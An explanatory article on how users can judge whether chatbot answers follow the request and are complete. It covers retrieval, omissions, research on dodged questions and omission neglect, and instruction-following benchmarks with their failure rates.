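# How users judge whether an AI answer follows the task and is complete

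## What there is to judge besides correctness

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to look up facts, summarise documents, compare options and draft work for others to read. Discussion of whether to trust the results has mostly concerned *correctness*, meaning whether the statements in an answer are true. But an answer can contain only true statements and still be bad, because the chatbot may have misread the request, worked from an old document, ignored a length limit or left half the question unanswered.

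### From request to answer

A *request* is everything the user has asked a chatbot for in a conversation, including in attached files and earlier turns. Most requests contain several *requirements*, which are demands that someone could check separately, such as a date range, a format or a sub-question. The chatbot's *task reading* is its interpretation of the request, and much of it concerns things the user never typed. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, wants the model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and its constitution for Claude gives an example of each error. Offering only one word to someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may be too literal, because they may want several to choose from. Adding new content to an essay when the user asked for help with its flow is probably too liberal. Anthropic also wants Claude to ask when a request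 is truly ambiguous.

Users can rarely judge directly whether the model understood them, because its reading of the task normally shows only in the answer. Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, but users see at most a summary of it, according to OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave. The model may also be working from a different request than the one the user has in mind. A long ChatGPT conversation can exceed what the model can process, in which case the software drops part of it, possibly without the user's knowledge. Companies that build products on a model also add their own standing instructions, which users often can't see. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test case in which a poetry bot's developer allows one haiku per reply and a user asks for three. One haiku is the right response under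 OpenAI's rules, since developers' instructions outrank users', but the user sees that two are missing.

When a request needs material from outside the model, the system searches the web or a document collection, a step called *retrieval*. The system often writes its own search terms, so a misreading of the request carries over into the search. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries. If a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a receptor on some immune cells, the first query might be "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". ChatGPT can also use saved details about the user. If it has saved that the user is vegan, it might turn a question about nearby restaurants into a search for vegan ones.

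A model may see only part of an attached file. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, the business version of ChatGPT gives the model up to 110,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of document text directly. If a single document is longer, the model gets the first 110,000 tokens, and a search index supplies passages from the rest that look relevant. This works well for specific questions, but OpenAI warns that it can work poorly for comparing several large files. One search may be enough to find the policy on early retirement, but a question that also covers parental leave and overseas transfer may need three, and some of the models run only one per prompt.

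Users judge *source fit* by asking whether the material the system used is relevant to the request and current and authoritative enough for it. OpenAI cautions that search results can be incomplete or outdated, and advises users to open the cited source and check its date. Incomplete results can be especially hard to spot. In a case from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), an archive search displayed the first 20 of 4,772 documents from 1920, and an AI assistant gave the total as exactly 20. Three automated checkers all rejected that answer when the search output included a line stating that 4,752 more documents matched. Without such a line, comparing the answer with the output gives little evidence of the error.

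The system then selects from its material and composes the text. The user can judge whether the result meets each requirement, which is *instruction following*, and whether it covers the whole question. *Coverage* is the share of the necessary content that an answer contains, including content the user didn't ask for. For example, someone who asks how to treat a wasp sting has not requested the signs of a dangerous allergic reaction, but a complete answer needs them. An *omission* is something the request needs that the answer leaves out without saying so. Disclosure matters because a gap is much easier to deal with when the user knows about it, and OpenAI wants its models to be explicit when they cannot fulfil an instruction.

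Finally, users can judge whether an answer is true and whether it is *faithful*, meaning that its statements match its sources, even if the sources are wrong. An accurate summary of a mistaken article is faithful but incorrect. If an answer makes a true statement but links to a page that doesn't contain it, the statement is correct but unfaithful.

### How the layers come apart

Researchers do not always keep these layers separate. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers, a complete answer is one that addresses all parts of the question and omits nothing crucial, which is close to coverage as defined above. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in automated grading, also has a scale for completeness, but its scale for "logical correctness" covers both whether an output is accurate and whether it addresses the input. An answer could lose marks on that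 scale for either problem, and the score alone would not show which.

A model can easily give an answer that is faithful to its source but doesn't do what the user asked. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi, Globerson and colleagues, 2025), a set of factuality tests from Google, includes a test that gives a model a document and a request and checks whether the document supports every claim in the response. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports this, but the reply doesn't explain the fall. Because a model could score well with such evasive answers, the test has a second step, taken from *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang, Alberti and colleagues, 2025), in which AI judges decide whether the response sufficiently addresses the request. A response that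 doesn't is counted as inaccurate, even if everything in it is true.

Choosing a model only by how rarely it makes false statements can mean getting less complete answers. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 1,813 everyday questions about photographs, such as what a dish is, what goes into it and how it is made. They scored each answer against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, with about 15 checks per question. An AI judge marked each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. The best-scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest contradiction rate, 2.6%, but missed 38.6%.

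The rubrics include helpful background as well as essentials, so the percentages count some omissions that a user would not mind. Some questions also have more than one complete answer. If someone asks which dishes use an ingredient, Chen and colleagues may require any two from a list of seven, so two answers with no dish in common can both pass.

Later layers also depend on earlier ones, which separate scores don't show. How the system interprets the request shapes what it retrieves, and what it retrieves limits what it can write. If the system misreads the request, a user who confirms every fact in the answer is no closer to answering the original question.

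### An invented example

In this invented example, a manager attaches the company's current leave policy and asks an AI for a table of at most ten rows comparing parental leave for part-time and full-time staff, flagging any change due next April. Last year's edition of the policy is still in the same project folder, and the AI's search step takes its passages from that edition.

The reply opens with "Here is an overview of parental leave under your company's policy" and continues with a neat table of eight rows, including sixteen weeks of paid leave and eight weeks' notice. All eight rows describe full-time staff. The current rules for them are the same as last year's, so every sentence is true. But the reply leaves out part-time staff, and it doesn't mention that paid leave will rise to eighteen weeks in April under a clause that appears only in the current edition.

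The manager could check this reply in several ways. The times are rough guesses.

| Check | Cost | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reply for sense | Under a minute | Nothing; it is clear and plausible |
| Count the rows | Seconds | Nothing; eight is within the limit |
| Look up each figure in the policy | Ten minutes | Nothing, except by luck; the figures match both editions |
| Reread the request beside the reply and tick off each demand | A minute or two | The missing part-time staff and the silence about April |
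| Find out which document the figures came from | Seconds if the reply names the edition, longer if not | The old policy |
| Read everything on parental leave in the current policy | Half an hour | All three faults, and anything the manager forgot to ask about |

People usually check an answer by looking up its figures, but here that may do harm, because eight confirmed figures make the table look reliable. The opening sentence also makes the reply more convincing. An answer that echoes the request can give the impression that its content fits the request too, which Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) call the *illusion of relevance* in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*.

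Checking an answer against each demand in the prompt, as some researchers do with their own prompts, takes far less effort and requires no knowledge of leave rules. But it would show only that the answer omits April, not why. The omission could mean that no change is due, or that the system never had the relevant clause. Suppose the manager writes back to ask about April, and the system, still working from last year's edition, replies that the policy lists no change for next April. That reply is faithful to its source but false of the policy now in force. The follow-up has replaced an omission with an error, which the same check would miss because the reply now addresses April.

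Only a check against the source can reveal the cause, and the reply may not make that easy. OpenAI suggests instructing the model to give the section number and exact text behind each answer. This would probably have helped the manager notice the wrong edition fairly quickly. It would not have helped with the part-time staff, because a missing row has no passage to cite. The only check that catches everything takes about as much work as making the table by hand, which the manager was presumably trying to avoid.

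### What different kinds of study can show

No single method can settle whether people in the manager's position notice such faults. Experiments from before chatbots can show whether readers in general have trouble noticing what a text leaves out. Tests of AI systems can show how often they fail on a chosen set of requests, but not whether anyone would notice. For example, Guo and Wolfe found that OpenAI's models complied with the Model Spec on 72% to 89% of 596 prompts, depending on the model. They warned against taking the absolute figures too seriously because the prompts do not reflect the mix of real use.

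Controlled experiments can measure how many readers catch a fault that the experimenter knows is there. The result depends heavily on the instructions. *Prompted detection* means noticing a fault when asked to look for that kind of fault, and *unprompted detection* means noticing it without being asked, which is the manager's situation. Rating studies can show which qualities people reward when they score or compare answers, and a low score for an incomplete answer is some evidence that the rater noticed the gap.

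Observed sessions can show what people do with answers to their own questions and what reasons they give. Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched 16 academic researchers think aloud as they worked, and found that they checked whether answers were relevant as well as true. The team acknowledges that it could not observe most of the quick decisions not to verify, so the method captures deliberate checks better than skipped ones.

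In the survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods included looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources. Both are mainly ways to test whether an answer is true, so someone who did both carefully could still have accepted the manager's table.

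Conversation records can show how users respond to faults in ordinary use, for instance by complaining or repeating a requirement, but they don't show when a user has overlooked an omission. Trials of checking aids can show whether a change to the interface, such as listing the requirements beside the answer, helps people catch more faults, and how much extra time it takes.

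## Why off-target and missing content is hard to notice: theory and experiments from before chatbots

People may not notice that an answer fails to address their question because they normally assume it does. Philosophers of language described this assumption long before chatbots existed, and psychologists have since measured how often listeners and readers fail to notice off-target answers and missing information. Their experiments concern politicians, products and a school merger, so some of the findings apply to chatbot answers better than others.

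### Why people expect a reply to fit

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation rests on a *cooperative principle*, the expectation that people will contribute what the exchange needs. Its four maxims are that speakers should give the right amount of information, tell the truth, be relevant and be clear. Speakers often break these maxims, but listeners interpret what they hear as if the maxims held. If someone asks whether the pharmacy is open and hears "It's Sunday", they will probably supply the missing connection and take that as a no, even though the reply doesn't mention the pharmacy.

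This habit makes conversation efficient, but it can hide an answer's faults. Listeners who assume that a reply is relevant may supply a link to the question that the speaker never made. If they also assume that the speaker has given the right amount of information, they have no reason to look for gaps.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later built a theory of communication on relevance. As Saracevic (2007) explains in a review of research on the concept, they hold that anyone who addresses another person claims their attention, and so implies that the message is worth it. A message is more relevant the more the listener gains from it and the less effort it takes to process. On this view, an easy, informative answer to a question close to the one asked might well seem relevant. But this is only an inference from the theory, which had little evidence behind it when Saracevic wrote. Sperber and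 Wilson supported it with invented dialogues, and Saracevic complained that no experimental tests had followed in two decades.

### On topic but not useful

Information scientists care about relevance because search systems have to decide which documents to return. They distinguish between *topical relevance*, whether a document is about the subject of the search, and *situational relevance*, whether it helps with the task the searcher is working on. According to *The concept of relevance in IR* (information retrieval) by Borlund (2003), many researchers regard situational relevance as the most realistic type from the user's point of view.

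Every row of the parental leave table in the invented example was topically relevant, but the table wasn't much use to a manager who needed the rules for part-time staff and the change due in April. Conversely, some articles help with a problem without being about it.

Topical relevance is usually easy to see because the answer shares words with the request. Judging usefulness takes knowledge, because the user has to think about the task. Saracevic suggests that people with little expertise in a subject judge relevance somewhat as a machine would, by matching topics. If that is right, people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject are the most likely to accept an answer just because it is on topic.

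### Answers to a different question

The best-known experiments on off-target answers are four studies in Rogers and Norton's *The Artful Dodger* (2011), which used recordings of a mock political debate. After one speaker answered a question about education, a second gave an answer about the cost of health care that began "I am glad you asked me about this." This answer was identical in every version, and only the question before it changed. Some listeners heard the moderator ask about health care, others about illegal drugs and, in one study, others about the War on Terror.

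Afterwards, listeners picked from four options the question that the second speaker had been asked, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Rogers and Norton counted a dodge as detected if the listener picked the right question. The mismatch was easy to see for people who looked for it. When 48 other people read the answer as text and chose the question it fitted best, 94% chose the one about health care.

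| Study | Question asked | What listeners experienced | Recalled the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: video, 333 people | Health care | All instructions combined | 85% |
| | Drugs | No particular instruction | 39% |
| | Drugs | Told to note how they felt about the speakers | 25% |
| | Drugs | Told to check whether the speakers answered | 69% |
| 2: audio, 243 people | Health care | No particular instruction | 82% |
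| | Drugs | No particular instruction | 54% |
| | War on Terror | No particular instruction | 70% |
| 3: video, 275 people | Health care | Fluent answer | 84% |
| | Health care | Halting answer | 84% |
| | Drugs | Fluent answer | 67% |
| 4: video, 288 people | Health care | Question not on screen | 85% |
| | Health care | Question on screen | 95% |
| | Drugs | Question not on screen | 39% |
| | Drugs | Question on screen | 88% |

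Study 1 compares unprompted with prompted detection. Without a particular instruction, 39% of listeners recalled the drug question. When told to check whether the speakers were answering the question, 69% recalled it, so almost a third still got it wrong. Across the three groups who heard the drug question, 40% of listeners believed that the moderator had asked about health care, apparently because they remembered the topic of the answer as the topic of the question.

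Rogers and Norton think that listeners miss dodges because they are busy deciding whether they like and trust the speaker. As evidence, they note that listeners given no instruction did not differ significantly from those told to attend to their feelings about the speakers. This evidence is fairly weak, since each group had only about 50 people and the groups differed by 14 percentage points.

Study 2 varied how far the question was from the speaker's answer about health care. More people recalled the question when it was about the War on Terror than when it was about drugs, a topic closer to health care. Listeners also rated how trustworthy, likeable, honest and capable the speaker was, on a scale from 1 to 6. He scored 3.46 when he answered the right question and 3.28 when he dodged the drug question, which was not a significant difference. He scored only 2.75 when he dodged the terrorism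 question.

In Study 3, an actor gave the same answer to the health care question, but with pauses and "um"s. Listeners rated this speaker 2.78, lower than the speaker who fluently answered the wrong question (3.24). The fluent answer to the right question scored 3.31, only slightly more than the fluent answer to the wrong one.

In Study 4, the question appeared on the screen during the answer, as it does on some television networks, and recall of the drug question rose from 39% to 88%. Rogers and Norton expect that a vague caption such as "the economy" might instead make dodging easier, because an answer to a different question would still fit the caption.

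All these rates measure whether people remembered the question, which is not quite the same as noticing a dodge. A question that stays on the screen is easier to remember, whether or not the viewer compares it with the answer. In Study 2, listeners who recalled the question about terrorism tended to rate the speaker lower, as expected if they had noticed the dodge. Among listeners to the drug version, recall was unrelated to the ratings. They may have noticed the dodge and not minded, or they may have remembered the question without noticing that he hadn't answered it, in which case the true detection rate was below 54%.

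The rates also varied considerably between studies, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. With no instruction and no caption, recall of the drug question was 39%, 54%, 67% and 39% in the four studies, and the researchers do not explain why it varied.

### From a speaker to a page

Unlike these listeners, chatbot users wrote the question themselves, can usually see it above the answer, and can reread both. They also need the answer for something, whereas the listeners were watching other people's conversation. Rogers and Norton suggest that an employer questioning an employee would be more motivated to spot a dodge than a casual television viewer. So forgetting the question is probably a smaller problem with chatbots, at least for short requests.

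Users may lose track of what they asked for when the request is long. A request that spans several turns and an attached file does not fit on one screen, and few people can keep a dozen requirements in mind while they read. Keeping the request in view helps only if users compare it with the answer, and trials of displays that do this have begun to test whether they do.

The social explanation is harder to apply to chatbots. People reading a chatbot's answer may not be considering whether they like its author, but they may well be judging how competent the system is, which could compete for their attention in a similar way. The fluency explanation is easier to apply. Chatbots write smoothly whether or not they have understood the request, so fluency is weak evidence that they have understood it. If readers reward fluency as listeners did, they will also give credit to fluent answers that are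 off target.

Perhaps the biggest difference is that Rogers and Norton replaced the entire question, whereas a chatbot more often answers most of a request and misses one part. Most of the text is then relevant, which can add to the illusion of relevance described earlier. A partial miss is probably harder to catch than a politician's dodge, but these four studies did not test it.

### Missing information

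People tend to overlook missing information and form strong opinions without it, which consumer researchers call *omission neglect*. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) describes a 1992 experiment in which people evaluated a camera after reading about either a few or many of its good features. Those who knew little or a moderate amount about cameras gave similar ratings, with similar confidence, whether they had read about a few features or many, even though they considered the missing features important.

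Sanbonmatsu and colleagues then looked for the reason in three experiments. In one, 171 students read a description of a bicycle made up of four comments. One version covered cornering, comfort, frame strength and styling, and the other covered components, warranty, weight and ride. The students then listed the features that matter most in judging any bicycle. On average they named 2.25 of the four features they had just read about and 1.23 of the other four. The description had shaped their idea of what a good description should contain. If the same thing happens with chatbots, a user new to a subject will judge how complete an answer is by a standard taken from that answer.

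Students who knew a lot about bicycles split their answers more evenly, naming on average 2.22 features from the description and 1.78 from outside it. But only 18 of the 171 students were in this group, so the result is suggestive at best.

Comparing two descriptions can reveal what one leaves out. In the next experiment, 83 students evaluated a car from its price and three good features. On a scale from −4 to +4, they rated it 1.29 on its own and 0.66 when they also read about a second car with six other good features. The second description drew attention to features the first had left out, and students no longer gave extra weight to the first car's three listed features.

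The last experiment tested whether a list helps people notice missing information. Before rating a car described by three features, 98 students divided 100% among car features according to importance. One group received a list of nine features, including the three in the description, plus a line for "all other attributes". The other group received only the three features and the same extra line. Students with the short list gave the three features 80.8% of the total weight, while those with the full list gave them 34.7%. The full-list group also rated the car lower, at 0.31 compared with 1.65.

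Some of the difference in weights may be an artefact, since people tend to spread percentages over whatever lines a form offers, but that wouldn't so easily explain why the car's rating dropped. It seems that inviting students to consider "all other attributes" did little to make them think of those attributes, while naming them did a lot. In a 1978 study with much the same result, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people how often various problems keep a car from starting. When the researchers deleted three of the six named causes, people should have moved those cases to "all other problems", but they mostly assigned them to the causes still on the list.

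Grice's maxims could explain part of this. Participants may have assumed that the experimenter would tell them whatever was most important, which would make relying on the description reasonable. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because knowledgeable participants presumably follow the same conversational rules but did not rely on the description. This argument depends heavily on the 18 bicycle experts. The researchers also describe judgements from limited information as overconfident, but confidence did not differ significantly between the groups in their two car experiments.

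People do not always ignore gaps. Johnson and Levin (1985), in *More than Meets the Eye*, found that people rated televisions less favourably the more information was missing. This may be compatible with the evidence that people ignore gaps. According to Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, people adjust for missing information when they judge several items described in different amounts of detail, but tend not to when they judge only one. Chatbot users typically have only one answer to judge.

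People also differ in how well they account for missing information. In the experiments in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), some participants fully corrected for information that the set-up had kept from them, while many formed exactly the beliefs one would expect if they had ignored it completely. *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* reports that people spot omissions more often when they judge something near rather than distant, and when they think in concrete rather than abstract terms. Noticing an omission may not be enough, however, as *Missing Product Information Doesn't Bother Consumers as Much as It Should* found that people were much too forgiving when sellers deliberately withheld information.

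People seem to get worse at noticing missing information as time passes. Hernandez, Costa Filho and colleagues (2023), in *The benefits of deciding now and not later*, taught people which features of a product matter and then had them choose between incompletely described options, either immediately or after a delay, such as a week. Across three experiments, people who chose later were worse at detecting missing information, felt more confident and were less likely to put off the choice. They also describe a 1991 study in which people read about a bicycle's ride and handling but not its durability. Those who rated its durability a week later rated it higher, and more confidently, than those who did so right after reading. So a user who returns to a saved AI summary after a week may be less likely to spot a gap than on the day they read it.

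### Feeling informed with half the information

The experiments on products mostly measured opinions, but *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) asked people directly whether they had enough information. Its 1,261 participants in the United States read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another one or stay put and hope for rain. The full article contained three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. About four in five participants read only the neutral point and the three arguments for one side.

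Readers of the shortened articles rated their information just as adequate as readers of the full article did (estimated difference 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, 95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.022), and they felt equally competent to decide. But the missing arguments strongly affected their recommendations. Of those who read the full article, 55% favoured a merger. The share was about 33 percentage points higher among those who read only the case for merging, and about 32 points lower among those who read only the case against.

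People with half the information were also slightly more confident in their recommendation (71 against 65 on a 100-point scale). Gehlbach and colleagues attribute the difference to having less information. It could equally arise because the shortened articles were one-sided, since three arguments that agree make for an easier decision than six that conflict. An experiment that removed arguments evenly from both sides could separate the two explanations.

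Some participants then read a second article with the arguments they had missed, which reversed the overall effect. The researchers had predicted that these people would stick to their first view, and about two-thirds did. But enough of them switched that the groups ended up recommending a merger about as often as people who had read everything at once.

Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the participants had no way of knowing that anything was missing, but they say real life is often like that. Chatbot users know what they asked for, so they could in principle notice that an answer skips one of their sub-questions. But they are in the same position as the participants when an answer leaves out something they didn't know to ask for, such as the warning signs of an allergic reaction to a wasp sting.

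### Some illustrative arithmetic

Suppose a complete answer to a question needs eight points, and a chatbot gives five, all true. The answer is 100% correct, but its coverage is five out of eight, or 62.5%. A user who looks up all five points will confirm that they are true but won't learn from this that three others are missing.

Whether the user notices the three omissions depends on what they already know. Let q be the probability that they know any given point well enough to notice its absence, and m the number of omissions. If the points are independent, the chance of noticing at least one omission is 1 − (1 − q)^m, and the chance of noticing all of them is q^m. The table gives the results for three omissions.

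| Chance of knowing each point (q) | Notices at least one | Notices all three |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 88% | 13% |
| 80% | 99% | 51% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a novice can have a decent chance of sensing that something is missing but almost no chance of filling every gap from memory. Even someone who knows 80% of the subject would find all three gaps only about half the time. So a user who finds one omission shouldn't just add it and move on, because there may well be others.

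Assuming independence can overstate a novice's chance of noticing that something is missing. If all three omissions concern one subtopic that the user either knows or doesn't, the chance of noticing at least one falls from 49% to 20%, though the chance of noticing all three rises to 20%. The model also assumes that people notice the absence of whatever they know, which the studies of omission neglect give reason to doubt. If a user who knows a point notices its absence only half the time, the chance of noticing at least one of three independent omissions falls from 49% to 27%.

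### What a coverage check needs

Checking a stated claim is a limited task, because the user knows what to look for and one good source is normally enough. If an answer gives the notice period for parental leave as eight weeks, for example, the user can compare that with the relevant clause in the current policy.

An omission gives no such lead. To find an omission, the user needs a list of what the answer should contain, and the list has to come from somewhere other than the answer. The request can serve as the list for explicit requirements. For everything else, the user has to draw on expertise, use a guideline or checklist, or read the full source. The list can also have gaps, which the user won't find by checking the answer against it.

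Designers of search systems face the same asymmetry. Since 1955, according to Saracevic, they have measured performance by *precision*, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and *recall*, the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. A searcher can estimate precision by looking through the results. Recall also depends on relevant documents missing from the results, so measuring it requires some independent knowledge of the whole collection.

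### Can anyone guarantee completeness?

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) argues that completeness can be guaranteed only for properties that someone can specify formally, such as those of equations or program syntax. For open questions about the world, including medical diagnosis and fact-checking, a checker can establish at most that the statements it was given are correct.

One of Yin's examples is a maths problem with two solutions, 0 and 2. An AI system proposed only 2. A checker substituted 2 into the problem, found that it worked and passed the answer. It could not catch the missing 0 because it was never given 0 to test. More substitution would not help, and testing more numbers could still miss a solution between them. Instead of testing individual numbers, a symbolic solver caught the omission by computing the full set of solutions and comparing it with the system's answer.

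Checking that an answer is correct means showing that every item in it has the required property, while checking that it is complete means showing that it includes everything with that property. An answer can pass either check and fail the other. Checking completeness requires a way to determine everything that has the property. A solver can do this for some equations, but nobody can do it for "everything a patient with this symptom should know".

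Yin allows for a limited exception. The Alvarado score, a clinical rule for suspected appendicitis, uses eight findings. A program that applies it can identify exactly which of the eight are missing from a patient's record and how much they could change the score. In one fictional case, the possible scores ranged from 3 to 8, too wide for a definite diagnosis. The program accounts for every finding in the rule, but it cannot determine whether the patient has an illness that the rule doesn't cover.

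The argument seems right as a claim about strict guarantees, largely because it follows from the definitions. Yin's experiments add little support and were not designed to prove it. In three runs on 20 maths problems, an AI model solved between 13 and 16 with the full checking system and all 20 each time without it.

But the distinction between formal and open questions is not the most useful one for someone checking an answer, because many requests fall in between and most users don't need a proof. "Does the table cover both part-time and full-time staff?" is not a formal question, since someone has to decide what counts as covering them, but there are only two groups to look for, so a person can check in seconds. "Did the answer include everything the policy says about parental leave?" takes longer to check, but a careful reader who finishes the policy can be fairly sure.

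Sampling can also provide evidence, though not a guarantee, if there is a definite collection to sample from. Suppose an AI system has sorted a large archive into relevant and irrelevant documents, and a person reads 300 randomly chosen documents from the irrelevant pile. If none is relevant, the person can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the pile was wrongly rejected. In a pile of 100,000 documents, several hundred relevant ones could still have been missed, and one of them might be the document that matters.

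Yin acknowledges that formal completeness doesn't show that anyone specified the right thing. A program could prove that it had extracted every number from last year's leave policy, and the manager would still have the wrong figure for April.

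## Tests of how well systems read requests and follow instructions

Checking an answer against the request is worth the effort only if systems often get requests wrong. Researchers measure how often this happens with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of requests for which they decide in advance what an answer must do to comply. The best models tested in 2025 and 2026 failed on about a sixth to a half of difficult requests, depending on the benchmark. Ordinary requests are probably easier, but they are also vaguer, and benchmarks mostly leave out vague requests.

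### Requirements a program can check

The simplest benchmarks use requirements that a short program can verify. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum word count, a fixed number of bullet points or a ban on commas. IFEval excludes instructions like "write with a funny tone" because there is no clear standard for whether an answer meets them.

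Even these checks can give wrong results. If the user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a simple text match may fail because of the formatting symbols. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser score that strips out formatting and can ignore an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:". But the looser score may pass an answer that breaks a word limit, because removing the first line shortens it. On the strict score, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the individual instructions but met every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts. The lower figure matters more to users, because an answer that meets two requirements out of three still needs fixing.

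By 2025 even small models scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 types of instruction. They wrote 58 new types, such as writing two statements for every question, and attached them to 300 real user prompts. On this benchmark, IFBench, leading models such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%.

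Scores have risen since then, but unevenly. Grok 4.3 has the top score, 83.3%, on *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. In May, Ai2 (2026), the institute that built IFBench, listed GPT-5.5 at 75.9% and the leading Claude models at 54.3% to 58.6%. One of those, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis's index of general ability at the time. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers invest heavily in training for coding and tool use, and that this training rarely improves precise instruction following. A model's general reputation is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will keep to a format.

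A model can also pass such checks and still do the task badly. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Many models would write a usable recipe but break the rule, while models trained specifically on checkable requirements tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. In one experiment, this training raised a small model's IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6 but lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3.

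### Requirements that need a judge

No program can reliably check whether an answer suits its audience or stays within its scope, so researchers write a rubric and have an AI model mark each criterion. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 1,645 expert-written prompts with up to 20 criteria each, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. GPT-5 scored highest, at 77.9%.

MultiChallenge, from the data company Scale AI, tests systems in longer conversations. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) lists the four abilities it covers: keeping to earlier instructions, using information from earlier turns, staying consistent and reliably editing successive versions of a text. ComplexIF, by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), has one set of tasks with format rules and another with requirements about meaning. The table gives leading results on these benchmarks.

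| Benchmark | How it works | Leading results | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | A program checks one or two format rules | Grok 4.3, 83.3%; Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, 82.9% | Artificial Analysis |
| AdvancedIF | An AI judge checks up to 20 criteria | GPT-5, 77.9%; Gemini 3 Pro, 74.7% | He and colleagues |
| MultiChallenge | An AI judge checks the last reply in a conversation | Gemini 3 Pro, 65.7%; GPT 5.1 Thinking, 63.4% | Scale Labs |
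| ComplexIF, format | A program checks one to three format rules | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48.4% | Xu and colleagues |
| ComplexIF, meaning | AI judges check most of the 1 to 20 criteria | Claude Opus 4.6, 76.5% | Xu and colleagues |

The AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge results are for models that now have successors, but newer models do not seem to have solved the problem, at least in speech. The best score on the Scale Labs leaderboard for a spoken version of MultiChallenge is 60.4%, and a Gemini 4 model scores 58.4%.

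The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, which is one reason these figures are not estimates of how often models fail in everyday use. He and colleagues kept only prompts on which a model had already failed, and Scale Labs accepted a conversation only if at least three of six leading models failed it. Xu and colleagues also discarded any task that a strong model could not solve in eight attempts, so every failure on ComplexIF is one a strong model could have avoided.

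The judges make mistakes too. Xu and colleagues had three AI models judge the same answers. Any two judges agreed on 94% to 96% of the criteria, but since each judge passed about 90% of them, much of that agreement would have happened by chance. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 percentage points on average but barely changed how the models ranked.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on 820 texts already sorted into compliant and non-compliant. With a standard prompt, GPT-4.1 passed 347 of the 429 non-compliant texts. Many had the right topic and tone but broke a countable rule such as a word limit, and GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the number of words instead of counting them. With a more elaborate prompt, it wrongly passed only 41 texts but rejected 173 of the 391 compliant ones. GPT-4.1 is an old model,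 and a checker that wrote small programs for the countable rules did much better. But users who ask a chatbot whether an answer followed their instructions are relying on the same kind of judgement as GPT-4.1's, so it would be safer for them to count words and rows with ordinary software.

### How failures add up

If a system meets each of n requirements with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it meets all of them is p^n.

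| Chance of meeting each requirement | All of 3 | All of 5 | All of 10 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If a system meets each requirement 95% of the time, its answer to a request with ten requirements has about a 60% chance of meeting them all. But a user who checked one requirement at random would nearly always find it met.

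Treating failures as independent is a simplification. A system that meets each of ten requirements 95% of the time could meet all ten anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time. The figure is 95% if the failures all fall in the same answers, and 50% if no answer has more than one failure. Failures may cluster because some requests are harder than others, or because one misreading breaks several requirements. They may spread out when requirements conflict, as when a tight word limit leaves no room for the last sub-question.

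ComplexIF offers a way to test the formula. On its format tasks, the average model met between 33.4% and 40.1% of individual requirements, regardless of how many a task contained. The last column below shows the results we would expect from those rates if models met each requirement independently of the others.

| Format requirements in the task | Answers that met all of them | Prediction from independence |
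|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | |
| 2 | 20.5% | 11% to 16% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 4% to 6% |

Adding requirements lowers the pass rate, but by less than the formula implies, which suggests that failures cluster. Some of the clustering may come from the test's design. Averaging over strong and weak models produces it even if each model's own failures are independent, and the filter for solvable tasks probably removed the most difficult combinations. But Xu and colleagues found that most individual models also kept about a third of their single-requirement pass rate when a task had three requirements. If failures were independent, even a model that passed 41% of single-requirement tasks would keep only about 17% of that rate.

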